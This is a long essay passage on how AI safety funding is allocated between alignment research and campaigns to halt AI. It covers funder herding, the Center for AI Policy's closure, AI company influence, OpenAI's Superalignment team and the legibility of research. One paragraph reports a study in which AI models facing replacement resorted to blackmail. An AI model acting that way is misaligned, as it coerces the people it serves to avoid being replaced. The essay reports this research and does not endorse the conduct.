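Maxime Fournes, who runs PauseAI, saw something similar when he worked in quantitative finance. Da Rui and Fournes write that clients forgive a fund manager who loses money when everybody does, but leave one who loses money when others don't. They compare this to choosing a restaurant for a date, where a crowded, ordinary place is safer than an empty one with excellent food because nobody will blame the person who followed the crowd if the meal is bad. They apply the idea to politicians who privately worry about AI, but it could also apply to grantmakers. Colleagues who funded similar projects will understand if an alignment project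 fails, but they would be less forgiving of a grantmaker who was alone in backing a protest group that then embarrassed the field.

No one has measured how often AI safety grantmakers follow a majority view they privately doubt. If they do, publishing more evidence will not help much, because they already have doubts. Anonymous first votes might help, as might an employer who judges staff by their reasoning instead of by whether their colleagues agreed. Devenow and Welch (1996) distinguish managers who "hide in the herd" to avoid being evaluated from those who "ride the herd" to prove their quality. But concern for reputation doesn't always lead to conformity, and a new foundation that wants to be noticed may have good reason to depart from the majority.

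### When a leading scientist dies

Researchers may also defer to others when they choose what to study. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examined what happened in the life sciences when an eminent researcher died early. Of the almost 13,000 leading US scientists on its list, 452 had died while still active. The study used papers on closely related topics to define each scientist's fields, then compared the fields of those who had died with the fields of similar scientists who had lived.

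After a star scientist died, the number of papers by former collaborators fell by about 20 per cent relative to the comparison fields, while the number by everyone else rose by about 8 per cent. The outsiders drew on different earlier work, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars had kept rivals out by controlling grants or journals. Outsiders seemed reluctant to challenge a leader who was still alive.

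A leading figure can therefore keep good competing work out of a field without intending to, so the number of people who follow an approach partly reflects its leader's standing. But an 8 per cent increase is modest, and a similar effect in AI safety would explain little of the gap between about 600 technical workers and about 35 people working for a halt. The study also compared approaches within a scientific field, and a biologist who avoids a famous rival's subject makes a much smaller choice than an engineer who decides between research and political campaigning.

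### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy, which lobbied the US Congress for binding safety laws, is the best-documented case of repeated refusals in AI safety. It wanted independent audits of the most advanced AI systems and a small government office with the power to block their release. Its staff had found that any mention of a ban or pause brought blank stares and quickly ended the meeting, so it did not campaign for a halt.

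In 2024 several donors wrote the Center six-figure cheques after a half-hour video call, and Jason Green-Lowe, its executive director, thought hiring was the main limit on its growth. In 2025 its funding fell by more than half. By May it had ten staff, a minimum budget of $1.6 million a year and about $150,000 in the bank. Green-Lowe appealed to the public for donations and named eight organisations and individuals who had not given: Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, the Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund, MIRI, Scott Alexander and JueYan Zhang. The appeal failed, and the Center stopped active operations within weeks. It has since used a small reserve to review federal bills confidentially and support a network of volunteers. To restart, it would need about $150,000 a month for at least six months.

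One commenter on the appeal warned of adverse selection, in which the opportunities left for a late or poorly informed buyer tend to be those that better-informed buyers have rejected. Major funders usually know more than an individual donor, and they have little to gain from publicly criticizing a group they have turned down. If all of them have passed over a well-known group, a donor should therefore suspect that there is a reason, even if nobody will say what it is.

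The commenter allowed several exceptions. A donor might know why the funders had refused and disagree with them, have a low opinion of all eight, or know enough to judge the Center independently. A donation could also be reasonable if it was unlikely to do harm, but the commenter did not think that was true of political advocacy. He also doubted that the funders had refused only because lobbying is awkward for them to support, since he would then have expected them to recommend the Center to less constrained donors or say publicly that it did good work. He invited them to do so. Green-Lowe replied that he wished he could explain the refusals but was still confused about them.

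The size of this effect depends on how many separate judgments the eight refusals represent. If the eight funders resemble those in the earlier example who miss many good strategies, eight independent refusals would lower a donor's estimate of the probability that the Center is worth funding from 30 per cent to about 5 per cent. If the refusals represent only four separate judgments, the estimate would fall to 14 per cent, and if they represent two, to 21 per cent.

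A funder's refusal can also raise the value of a donation from someone else. In a comment on *Where I am donating in 2024*, Dickens's account of his giving, a representative of one group noted that the group had received a small preliminary grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund but nothing from the main round. The representative thought this should lower readers' opinion of the group's work but raise their estimate of what an extra donation would achieve. The second adjustment is reasonable only if the group is worth keeping open.

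### How many refusals were independent

Green-Lowe later published several of the replies he had received, and some of the funders commented publicly.

| Named as declining | What it told the Center or said in public |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | It thought highly of the Center's policy ideas but doubted its political skills, and it set an especially high bar for lobbying groups |
| Longview | The Center was doing good work, but Longview knew of more promising policy projects than its donors could fund |
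| Long-Term Future Fund | It sent a standard rejection in March 2024; three of its managers later gave different accounts |
| Macroscopic | It had consulted some of its advisers; it gave no reason |
| Manifund | It had not spoken with the Center before and was happy to handle donations to it |
| MIRI, Scott Alexander and JueYan Zhang | They had no specific criticism that they could share |

Manifund should not be on the list, because it never discussed the Center and so did not judge it. Open Philanthropy did assess the Center, writing that the group's lobbying record was better than it had first thought but still not strong enough. Longview also investigated the Center, but it based its decision partly on conversations with its donors.

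The Long-Term Future Fund's decision seems to reflect one well-informed opinion and a separate worry about the Center's message. One of the fund's managers, who had worked at the Center until February 2024, thought political advocacy was generally unpromising. Another said he did not know enough about the Center to have a strong view. A third worried that the Center would soften its warnings about extinction to gain influence.

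Some of the eight told Green-Lowe they had heard from third parties that the Center was not a good use of money. He did not name the third parties, and several funders may have heard from the same ones. One of the recommenders for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had supported the Center, wrote that he was no Washington insider and had mainly deferred to what people there told him. If several funders rely on the same few contacts in Washington, their decisions largely reflect those contacts' opinions.

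Funders were also reacting to the same news. One of the Center's founders left in the spring of 2024, less than a year after it started. A commenter guessed that donors had given easily because they knew and trusted him, and that his leaving explained the change. Green-Lowe largely agreed, and thought funders had read far too much into his departure. A former staff member, after talking to people who knew the funders, came to believe that the Center's mistakes had mattered more than he had thought. It had hired too quickly, put people in unsuitable jobs and lacked technical expertise.

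Bikhchandani and Sharma's *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (2001) uses the term "spurious herding" for people acting alike because they have the same information, not because they are copying one another. If eight funders refuse to fund an organization because a founder left, they may be right to take the departure seriously, but a donor who already knows about it learns little from their refusals.

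The known replies contain perhaps two to four separate assessments. On the figures above, that lowers a donor's estimate from 30 per cent to between 14 and 21 per cent. This drop is enough to justify the commenter's caution, but it is much smaller than eight separate assessments would produce. Most of the stated reasons also concerned the Center itself. Open Philanthropy wrote that several other advocacy groups were doing great work and that there were too few donors to fund them all. The closure is therefore weak evidence against lobbying for safety laws, and even weaker evidence against a halt, which the Center did not ask for.

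### When disbelief lowers the chances

A researcher can find a way to make an AI system more honest even if everyone else expects her to fail. But halting the race to build superintelligence requires voters, officials and several governments to take part, and they are less likely to do so if they think a halt is impossible, because they see no reason to try. Da Rui and Fournes call this belief self-fulfilling.

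They list five conditions for a pause:

1. a public mandate that makes it politically rewarding for leaders to sign an agreement
2. agreement among experts and other influential people that pausing is the responsible choice
3. enough political will in several major powers to make refusing to cooperate unattractive
4. a technical and legal framework that is ready to use
5. the ability to turn a sudden event into political action.

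All but the fourth depend largely on what people expect others to do. At a PauseAI conference in Brussels, Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with PauseAI's position but asked for more public support. If voters are waiting for politicians to take the idea seriously, each group's hesitation reinforces the other's.

Suppose a halt would have a 30 per cent chance of success with broad support and no chance without it. A donor who thinks there is a 90 per cent chance of broad support will put the chance of success at 27 per cent, while one who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance will put it at 3 per cent. They agree about the strategy's viability and disagree only about whether other people will support it. If the second donor's view spreads, broad support will not appear, and an observer may wrongly conclude that the strategy could never have worked.

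Some strategies would fail no matter how many people joined. If a government could train a dangerous system in secret and no inspection could find it, a treaty signed by every country might still not prevent a catastrophe. More supporters could fund research into better inspections, but that wouldn't help if detection were impossible. Low turnout and thin funding look the same whether a strategy is failing for lack of support or would fail anyway, so they can't be used to tell the two apart.

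The reasons pessimists give are more useful. Wider support could falsify a prediction about participation, such as "Congress will never agree", but public opinion has no effect on whether a claim about technology is true, such as "Nobody can detect a hidden data centre". Green-Lowe's pessimism about a halt concerned participation. He guessed that Congress would consider a blanket American moratorium only after protests on the scale of those against the Vietnam War, though he thought a smaller movement might be enough if there were credible evidence that Britain, the European Union and China would join.

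Supporters of a halt can overuse this argument, since the leaders of any failed campaign can say that it would have succeeded if more people had believed in it. To be testable, the claim needs a number, such as how many voters or governments would be enough, and some sign that support grows as people see others joining. Some obstacles would also remain even if expectations changed. Da Rui and Fournes argue that the story of an unstoppable race with China partly creates the race, and they point out that leading Chinese scientists have repeatedly signed warnings about catastrophic risk. But they also mention reports that Beijing is preparing a $295 billion plan for data centres, and a government that spends that much has an interest in continuing, whatever Western campaigners believe.

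Neglect can be self-fulfilling for alignment and augmentation too, because students avoid fields without jobs and investors avoid technologies that other investors avoid. But a small team can sometimes make a discovery without much support, while a small group of countries cannot stop everyone else from building AI unless it has a way to compel them. Pessimism among funders and activists is therefore weaker evidence about whether a halt is viable than about whether the other two strategies are.

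### Signs of herding

Bikhchandani and Sharma say an investor herds if she would have invested without knowing other people's decisions, but decides not to when she learns that others haven't. Outsiders rarely know what she would have done alone, so they can seldom prove herding from investment records. Researchers instead try to adjust for public news, then check whether investors' decisions are still more alike than expected.

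The timing of grants is the simplest thing to check. If small funders repeatedly support a group within months after a large funder does, and rarely before, they may be following the large funder. But the main funders all expect to give far more in 2026 than in 2025, and this could easily be a common response to faster AI progress. A better test would use the dates of funders' decisions and focus on periods without important news. It would also require records of refusals, which funders seldom publish.

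Shared backgrounds and advisers are another sign of herding. In 2025, Green-Lowe looked up the backgrounds of AI safety grantmakers at five large funders and found none who had made grants at a foundation outside effective altruism. He had an obvious grievance and relied on LinkedIn profiles and official biographies. If he was right, the funders had learned grantmaking from one another and would probably share some mistakes even without copying particular decisions. Funders could make this overlap easier to see by reporting whom they consulted about a grant, or at least how many of their advisers other funders had also used.

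Copied reasons are easier to spot when people write them down. *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors* is a guide to American groups that can lobby freely but cannot offer donors a tax deduction. It quotes a post by Tristan Williams, who had worked at the Center for AI Policy, saying that Open Philanthropy's large grants to one such group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, made it "likely the safest bet". A reader who saw the grants, the post and the guide might count three endorsements, although the first is the main reason for the other two. Funders who had investigated a group independently would be more likely to mention different strengths and weaknesses.

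The Survival and Flourishing Fund could directly show how its recommenders influence one another by publishing their estimates from before and after their discussions. Outsiders could then see how far the estimates had converged and whether they had moved towards one person's. Some of this movement might reflect good arguments rather than herding. Changes would be more suspicious if recommenders couldn't give a new reason for them.

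The last sign of herding is that many others reverse course after one leader does. The number of technical safety workers kept growing after MIRI gave up most of its technical research, so most researchers were not following MIRI. Funders may be more likely to follow Moskovitz, and his $10 million gift to MIRI in 2026 tests this. If other funders start supporting halt campaigns soon afterwards and cannot point to new evidence that a halt is achievable, their earlier refusals were probably not independent either.

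## How AI companies shape which safety work gets done

Many researchers can end up working on the same strategy without copying one another if that is where the jobs are. AI companies employ many of the field's technical researchers and own the models that much of its research depends on. They also have a more obvious reason than any foundation to favor some strategies over others, because a halt would stop them from developing the products they sell.

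### What a company's spending can show

Alignment research often improves a company's products too. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answer they prefer more likely. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, point out that this method began as a safety technique but also makes chatbots more helpful. Two OpenAI job adverts also combine safety with capability. *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* is for a team that tries to prevent severe accidents with AI agents "while preserving their ability to act effectively and autonomously", and *Researcher, Pretraining Safety* offers work on "safer, more capable base models".

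A company would therefore pay for much alignment research even if it had no prospect of making superintelligence safe. Suppose the company has a 95 per cent chance of funding the research if alignment is viable and a 90 per cent chance if it isn't. Someone who thought alignment had a 30 per cent chance of being viable should then raise that estimate to about 31 per cent on learning of the spending. The figures are invented, but any two probabilities so close together would have as little effect.

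The lack of company funding for a halt is even weaker evidence of whether one is viable. An AI company will almost certainly give nothing to a campaign to ban its main business, whether or not the campaign could win, and a campaign that could win threatens it more. Augmentation doesn't threaten the companies, but it doesn't help their products either, so they would have no commercial reason to fund it even if it were sure to work.

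If an AI company funded a campaign for a halt, that would be much better evidence that a halt is viable than a failure to fund one is evidence that it isn't, because the company would be acting against its own interest. Suppose the company had a 2 per cent chance of funding the campaign if a halt were viable and a 0.2 per cent chance if not. A single grant would then multiply the odds that a halt is viable by ten. The grant would be weaker evidence if the company was losing to its rivals and wanted a halt to stop them from getting further ahead. Company leaders' calls in 2026 to slow down are also stronger evidence than their earlier silence because they go against the companies' interests, though a speech is a smaller sacrifice than a grant.

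### Who employs and trains the researchers

Estimates of how many safety researchers work at AI companies vary widely. McAleese's 2025 count placed 15 per cent of technical safety researchers at four companies. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, found many more people, with a rough count of 373 full-time safety staff at a slightly different set of four companies, or 3.4 per cent of their workforce. OpenAI had about 200 of them and xAI had two or three. If all 373 were technical researchers, the companies' share of the field would be about 42 per cent. But Olson counted "safety-oriented roles", which probably include people who handle policy and misuse, so the true share is likely between 15 and 42 per cent.

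More people work on alignment than on a halt, even when company staff are excluded. McAleese's count has 17 technical workers for every person working on a halt, or 15 without company staff. The companies' influence on people they don't employ is harder to adjust for.

AI companies influence safety work partly by training researchers. The Anthropic Fellows programme pays people to do safety research for four months. Mentors from the company propose projects in line with its research priorities, and the fellows choose among them and shape the details. According to Anthropic, more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, and over 35 per cent of past fellows went on to join the company full time. If that rate holds for all 200, about 70 will have joined Anthropic, twice as many people as McAleese found working on the entire halt strategy.

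Anthropic's fellowship pays well for a training post. A University of Chicago listing gives the stipend as $3,850 a week, plus about $15,000 a month for computing and other research costs. MATS, the largest independent training programme for technical safety research, offered its fellows a $15,000 stipend for twelve weeks in the summer of 2026, plus housing, meals and $12,000 of computing. Anthropic's weekly stipend is about three times that of MATS.

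An Anthropic fellow costs the company about $127,000 over four months. If every fellow so far had these terms, the programme has cost about $25 million in less than two years, more than all the halt groups together would have spent in that time at their estimated $10 million a year. A fellow on these terms for a full year would cost about $380,000, nearly as much as the whole projected budget of PauseAI US. Newcomers who considered technical research and seeking a halt equally viable would mostly end up in technical research, because that is where they could earn a living.

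Company researchers also teach at independent programmes. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Ryan Kidd of MATS says a committee of 20 to 40 researchers, strategists and heads of organisations rates applicants to be mentors. About 27 per cent of the programme then running was on evaluations, 26 per cent on interpretability, 18 per cent on overseeing and controlling AI systems, and 10 per cent on governance. Kidd says many of the big companies are pursuing oversight and control, and the mentors in that area include staff of Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

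MATS mentors come from nonprofits and government institutes as well as companies, and about 80 per cent of its alumni now work in AI safety or security. Among more than 600 alumni of nine fellowships, an estimated 4.5 per cent were at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. It would therefore be wrong to treat such programmes as recruiting offices for the companies. They do, however, give newcomers a supervised way into technical research, and campaigning for a halt mostly lacks an equivalent.

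### What company researchers publish

Delaney and colleagues examined the papers on developing AI safely that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They searched the companies' websites and a preprint server, and kept papers that a company had put on its own site or whose first author worked at one of the companies. This left 80 papers, and they assigned each to the topic that best fitted its title and abstract. They also predicted which topics the companies would take up later.

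| Topic | Papers | Expected company interest |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 | Would stay strong |
| Mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings | 19 | Would stay strong |
| Robustness to unusual inputs | 10 | Would stay strong |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | 9 | Would stay strong |
| Tendencies to seek power | 3 | Would grow |
| Honesty | 3 | Would grow |
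| Systems that are safe by design | 2 | Would stay weak |
| Removing dangerous knowledge from models | 2 | Would grow |
| Model organisms, meaning simple models built to misbehave | 1 | Would stay weak |
| Safety when several AI systems interact | 0 | Would stay weak |
| Control of models that may be misaligned | 0 | Would grow if outsiders showed promise |

The first two topics account for 50 of the 80 papers. The zeros are uncertain because the search missed relevant DeepMind work on interacting systems when the first authors worked elsewhere or the titles lacked the search terms. Companies also keep some safety research private, especially when it would help a competitor build a better product, so a count of papers may understate the most commercially useful work.

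To make their predictions, Delaney and colleagues asked how each topic would affect a company's reputation, its position with regulators and the usefulness of its products. Model organisms did badly on all three. A company that deliberately builds a deceptive model may alarm the public, give lawmakers a reason to regulate, and make itself easier to sue because it knew of the danger. The work also does little to improve the company's products.

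Anthropic has pursued model organisms research anyway. By 2026 its fellowship listed both model organisms and control among its research areas. In one project, fellows put 16 leading models from several developers into simulated companies with access to email and sensitive information. When the models faced replacement or a conflict of goals, some from different developers resorted to harmful behaviour, including blackmail. Delaney and colleagues had allowed for this exception, since Anthropic's researchers pioneered the approach. Commercial incentives therefore don't fully determine which safety work a company does. Anthropic's spending on model organisms is also better evidence of what its researchers believe than its spending on human feedback, which it would want for its products in any case.

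Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared five companies with six American universities from January 2020 to March 2025. With the help of an OpenAI model, they picked out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from 9,439 on generative AI, and sorted them into eight categories. They divided credit for each paper among institutions by the share of its authors at each. The companies produced fewer generative AI papers than the universities (1,527 against 3,578), but those papers had more citations (119,845 against 78,858). In safety research, the companies' citations came mostly from alignment and from testing models before release, while the universities had more influence on ethics and bias.

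Citations are a doubtful measure of independent approval, though. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that the company-funded papers it studied were also more insular in what they cited. If company-funded researchers mainly cite one another, a high citation count partly reflects the size of their group and its citation habits.

Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words linked to high-stakes uses and harms, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Only 4 per cent of company papers mentioned them. They attribute this to commercial incentives and a preoccupation with extinction risk. But the figure for universities, which don't sell chatbots, was only 6 per cent, so commercial incentives can explain only a small part of the neglect. The case for commercial incentives is stronger for misinformation, where universities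 had 53 papers and companies 8, a much wider gap than in generative AI as a whole.

A company's publications also depend on what it wants to publicise. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used a language model to classify 86 posts from Anthropic, 59 from OpenAI and 233 papers from DeepMind, based only on their titles. The share classified as safety research was falling at Anthropic and rising at OpenAI. The author warns that Anthropic may be doing as much safety research as before while its product teams write more posts.

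All these studies count research papers, and pursuing a halt is political work that would seldom produce them. The studies can show which technical topics companies prefer, but not whether a company compared alignment with a halt and chose alignment on its merits.

### The Superalignment team

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems far more capable than people. Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* quotes the company's warning at the time that superintelligence could cause "the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction". Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team, and OpenAI publicly promised them 20 per cent of the computing power it then had. An outsider could reasonably have taken the promise as a sign that a leading company thought the problem could be solved.

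Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Goldman (2024) wrote that week that the team's work would become part of the company's broader research. Leike complained publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that the team never received the promised 20 per cent and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

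The promise had also been vague. According to Quartz, one person said OpenAI never made clear whether it meant 20 per cent or 5 per cent a year for four years. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*, which summarises a New Yorker investigation, puts the team's actual share at 1–2 per cent, well below either figure.

These accounts describe a struggle over chips and product launches, and none of them mentions OpenAI concluding that the research had failed. The team had begun to get results. It had tested whether a weaker model could supervise a stronger one, and had used GPT-4 to explain what individual neurons did in the much smaller GPT-2. Leike moved to Anthropic to continue similar work. In August, Fortune (2024) named eight more people who had left OpenAI, including Collin Burns and Steven Bills, who had worked on those experiments.

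Most of the evidence comes from people who had left OpenAI or who spoke anonymously, and the company's leaders may privately have thought the team's work unpromising. Outsiders could not have learned this from the change in resources, because a loss of faith in the research, a shortage of chips or a quarrel among executives would explain it about equally well. Anyone who had raised their estimate of alignment's viability because of the 2023 promise would have had to lower it ten months later, although alignment research itself had changed very little.

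### Funders with shares in AI companies

The interests of AI companies can also reach philanthropy through their owners. When Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, its founders and many of its staff gained shares they can eventually sell and give away. The Associated Press reported that the company was worth about $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading. Its seven founders have pledged 80 per cent of their wealth to charity, and Forbes estimated earlier in the year that each owned just over 1.8 per cent of Anthropic. If those stakes have not shrunk, the pledges are worth about $175 billion, or 175 times what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety and related work in 2026. However, the pledges cover all causes and are not legally binding. Coefficient's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) had already predicted that the AI boom would bring a surge of new philanthropy.

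Suppose a donor still holds $10 billion of such shares and is considering giving ControlAI the $50 million a year it has asked for. ControlAI estimates that this budget would give it about a 10 per cent chance of securing a ban on superintelligence. If a ban would halve the value of her shares, the gift would lower their expected value by $500 million, on top of the $50 million she gave. She might think a lower risk of extinction is worth paying that much for. But a gift to alignment research would not lower the value of her shares, and might even raise it.

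Many of these people joined Anthropic because they believed someone can build very powerful AI safely. Selling their shares would remove the financial conflict, but they would probably still believe this, and the people running any foundations they set up probably would too.

The OpenAI Foundation has a similar conflict of interest. It owns about a quarter of OpenAI, a stake worth roughly $220 billion when the company was valued at $850 billion, so a halt to AI development could destroy much of its endowment. Campaigners for a halt can't easily test the foundation's impartiality by applying for a grant because, according to Manifund, the foundation has no application process for AI safety funding.

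Jaan Tallinn has invested in both DeepMind and Anthropic. People in the field say he relies on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's outside recommenders because of this conflict of interest. Delegating reduces his influence but doesn't remove it, since he can still adjust the grants. The recommenders may also have industry ties of their own. However, Tallinn supports limits on AI that could reduce the value of his investments, which makes it harder to blame those investments for the small sums that campaigns to halt AI development have received through the fund.

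Holly Elmore makes a much more serious accusation against Open Philanthropy. She says that its staff gave her nonsensical reasons in 2023 for not exploring a pause, and that she now knows they did so because they served Anthropic's interests. She has published no document that shows this motive. The refusal doesn't prove it either, because the foundation would have made the same decision if, as it says, it was too uncertain to back particular measures.

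Coefficient, as the foundation is now called, adopted a policy in October 2026 that bears on part of the charge. When it and Good Ventures invest in for-profit AI or biosecurity companies, they will by default donate all the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bed nets. Coefficient says it aims to keep its funding of AI policy independent of any financial interest in the companies that policy would affect. It plans to have invested hundreds of millions of dollars in this way by the end of 2027, according to the malaria charity's account, which Manifund cites.

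The policy removes a motive for favouring AI companies in future, but it can't show what motivated anyone in 2023. It also doesn't affect friendships, career hopes or the wish for access to the companies, and Elmore's complaint is as much about these as about money. Moskovitz's $10 million gift to MIRI is better evidence against a fixed veto on the halt strategy, at least by 2026. Neither fact shows how Coefficient's staff would judge a halt if they had no connection with the industry.

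### Where company researchers know more

Company researchers can study the strongest models before anyone outside can, along with records of how people use the models and how they go wrong. Strauss and colleagues object that outsiders cannot check the companies' findings without the same data. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) adds that the industry controls evidence that governments would need to regulate it. But this access is also a reason to take the companies' technical judgments seriously. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) draws on interviews with experts about research on human participants. Three of the experts question the rigour or neutrality of company studies, while the paper itself stresses the value of the companies' data and talent.

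The advantage is greater for some topics than others. Kidd thinks researchers can do excellent interpretability work on freely available models, which are about as capable as the best models of a year or so earlier. Work on oversight and control depends more on the newest systems, because some worrying behaviour appears only when a model becomes too capable for a weaker one to supervise. Researchers likewise couldn't run experiments on debate, in which two AI systems argue and a person judges between them, until models could argue well enough.

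If several companies moved their researchers from one oversight method to another, outsiders would have good reason to think the second more promising, provided that both cost about the same and helped the products equally. Outsiders can compare a change in interpretability research with their own results more easily than a change in oversight. For example, Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's team was shifting towards safety work that can pay off within 18 months. Research that a company pursues despite a commercial reason to avoid it, as Anthropic did with model organisms, deserves extra weight as evidence.

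This knowledge may also give company researchers a better idea than anyone else of how hard alignment is. Their employers' budgets are a poor guide to their conclusions, because a company that became more pessimistic would probably hire more alignment researchers, just as an optimistic one would. The researchers' statements are more useful, particularly when they give something up to make them, as Leike did when he resigned. Kidd, whose programme trains people for these companies and relies on their staff as mentors, told The Cognitive Revolution that the race to build the most capable models seemed "very reckless" and that slowing it was "ultimately a job for governments".

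## Why work that is easy to evaluate attracts money

Even grantmakers with no ties to an AI company have to judge whether a project is good, and some projects are much easier to judge than others. If funders prefer work that is easy to evaluate, alignment could receive more money than halting or augmentation even if all three were equally likely to succeed.

People in AI safety call this legibility, but they use the word in two senses. A problem is legible to company leaders and officials if they can recognise it as a problem. Work is legible to a funder if the funder's staff can tell whether it is good. Often a problem is legible but the work on it isn't, or the reverse. Any official can see why a chatbot shouldn't help terrorists build a biological weapon, but it is hard to tell whether a year of lobbying on the subject achieved anything. Conversely, a mathematician can check a proof about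 a problem that no chief executive has heard of.

### Problems that leaders recognise

Wei Dai, who has written about AI risk for many years, uses the word in the first sense. *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (Dai, 2025) argues that company leaders are unlikely to release an AI system while a problem they recognise remains unsolved, but may well release one with a problem they don't understand. Solving the recognised problems therefore brings release closer and leaves less time to solve the others. Dai concludes that such work has low or even negative expected value, much like work that makes AI more capable. Dai also argues that explaining an obscure problem well enough for leaders to recognise it would be almost as good as solving it, because they would then wait for a solution.

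Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose leaders will delay the release until problem A is solved but have never heard of problem B, which researchers have a 10 per cent chance of solving in any year. If A takes six years, the chance that someone solves B before the release is 47 per cent. If extra researchers solve A in four years, that chance falls to 34 per cent. But if competition would force a release after four years anyway, the extra work on A removes one of the two dangers without lowering the chance of solving B.

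Dai was reluctant to give examples of obscure problems because most readers would dismiss them as unreal, but later published a list of problems, many of them philosophical. A philosopher who thought such problems were important had told Dai that AI researchers didn't seem very interested in working on them.

Dai adds that researchers and funders are also more likely to miss, and so neglect, problems that leaders can't recognise. This is plausible for topics within alignment, though Dai offers no data. It explains much less of the gap between alignment and halting, because "stop building it" is about the easiest proposal in the field to understand. Dai also thinks humanity should stop AI development first and then work patiently through the obscure problems. But he criticises MIRI for resting its case on one danger, a takeover by misaligned AI. If someone announced a breakthrough in alignment,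 the public would see no further reason for a halt, even though other dangers remained.

### Objections to Dai's argument

Several people who replied to Dai doubted that leaders would delay a release over any problem. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, caused a scandal by calling itself "MechaHitler". Dai answered that the argument could be limited to problems that would delay a release. The narrower argument still follows, but if very few problems would delay a release, very few researchers are doing the harm that Dai describes.

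Another commenter defended the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's move to Anthropic, which had prompted Dai's post. The commenter assumed that Carlsmith would work on the company's model spec, the document that sets out how its AI should behave. They argued that Anthropic would be extremely unlikely to delay a release over a mediocre spec, so without him dangerous AI would arrive just as soon, with a worse spec. They also argued that problems become easier to solve once people can demonstrate them in experiments, so the best time to work on a problem may be when it has become obvious. Dai also anticipated a reply from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, that researchers sometimes have to solve an obvious problem, such as aligning today's models, to learn how to solve an obscure one.

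John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, reached nearly the same conclusion as Dai for a different reason. He worried less about false confidence than about methods that solve an obvious problem by making an obscure one worse. His main example was reinforcement learning from human feedback. He distrusted any argument that a good thing is bad because of how other people will respond to it.

A commenter who had given up income to work on obscure problems raised the objection that matters most for funding. They asked how anyone could tell which people doing such work were making something worthwhile understandable and which were wasting their time. A funder who accepts Dai's whole argument still faces that question with every application.

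### Effort follows measurement

Economists have a standard model of what happens when an employer can measure only part of a job. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with the example of schoolteachers. Teachers paid according to their pupils' test scores may spend more time on the basic skills in the test and less on curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing. A fixed salary could produce better teaching, even though it doesn't reward any specific result.

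The same thing can happen with a grant. Suppose a funder wants a researcher to write papers and advise officials, but can judge only the papers. The researcher is happy to work 40 hours a week and doesn't mind how she divides them. If she spends a hours on papers and b hours on advice, the good she does is √(ab), so neither task is any use without the other. On a fixed salary, she is willing to spend 20 hours on each, as the funder asks, which gives √(20 × 20) = 20.

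Now suppose the funder adds a bonus for papers. An hour of advising tires her as much as an hour of writing but earns no bonus, so she stops advising entirely. Even if the bonus persuades her to work 45 hours, the result is √(45 × 0) = 0.

Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage is best whenever an essential task can't be measured, even if the worker doesn't mind financial risk. More generally, the reward for one task should be weaker when the other tasks competing for the worker's time are harder to measure. They use this to explain why home improvement contracts seldom reward builders for finishing on time. Homeowners also want courtesy and attention to detail, which a builder in a hurry would neglect.

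Most organisations need their grants renewed, and a renewal that depends on visible results acts like a bonus. This weakens the protection that a fixed grant should give to work nobody can measure. The grantmaker may be under similar pressure. Her employer can see which of her grantees published well-known papers, but can't observe a catastrophe that didn't happen. Even without a bonus, she may care how her record affects her next job. Holmström shared the 2016 Nobel prize in economics partly for work on such motives, and *Popular information* (Ellingsen, Persson and Persson, 2016) explains his finding that career concerns can make people work excessively hard early in their working lives.

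One remedy, based on the model, is to give the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people. A foundation could set up a separate team for campaigns or slow biology research, give it its own budget, and judge its staff by their reasoning. The Survival and Flourishing Fund does part of this with its round for human self-enhancement, where proposals for augmentation don't have to compete with papers on language models.

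### How reviewers score novel proposals

The multitask model is about incentives, but reviewers may also mark down unfamiliar ideas without any incentive to do so. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) tested this in a real grant competition at an American medical school, which attracted 150 short proposals on endocrine diseases. The researchers recruited 142 accomplished scientists from the school, who each scored 15 randomly chosen proposals for likely impact on a scale of 1 to 10, giving 2,130 scores in total. The reviewers worked alone, and applicants and reviewers didn't know one another's identities.

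To measure each proposal's novelty, Boudreau and colleagues had a professional librarian label it with standard medical subject terms, about 12 on average. They then searched PubMed, a database of medical research, for every pair of those terms and calculated what fraction had never appeared together in a published paper.

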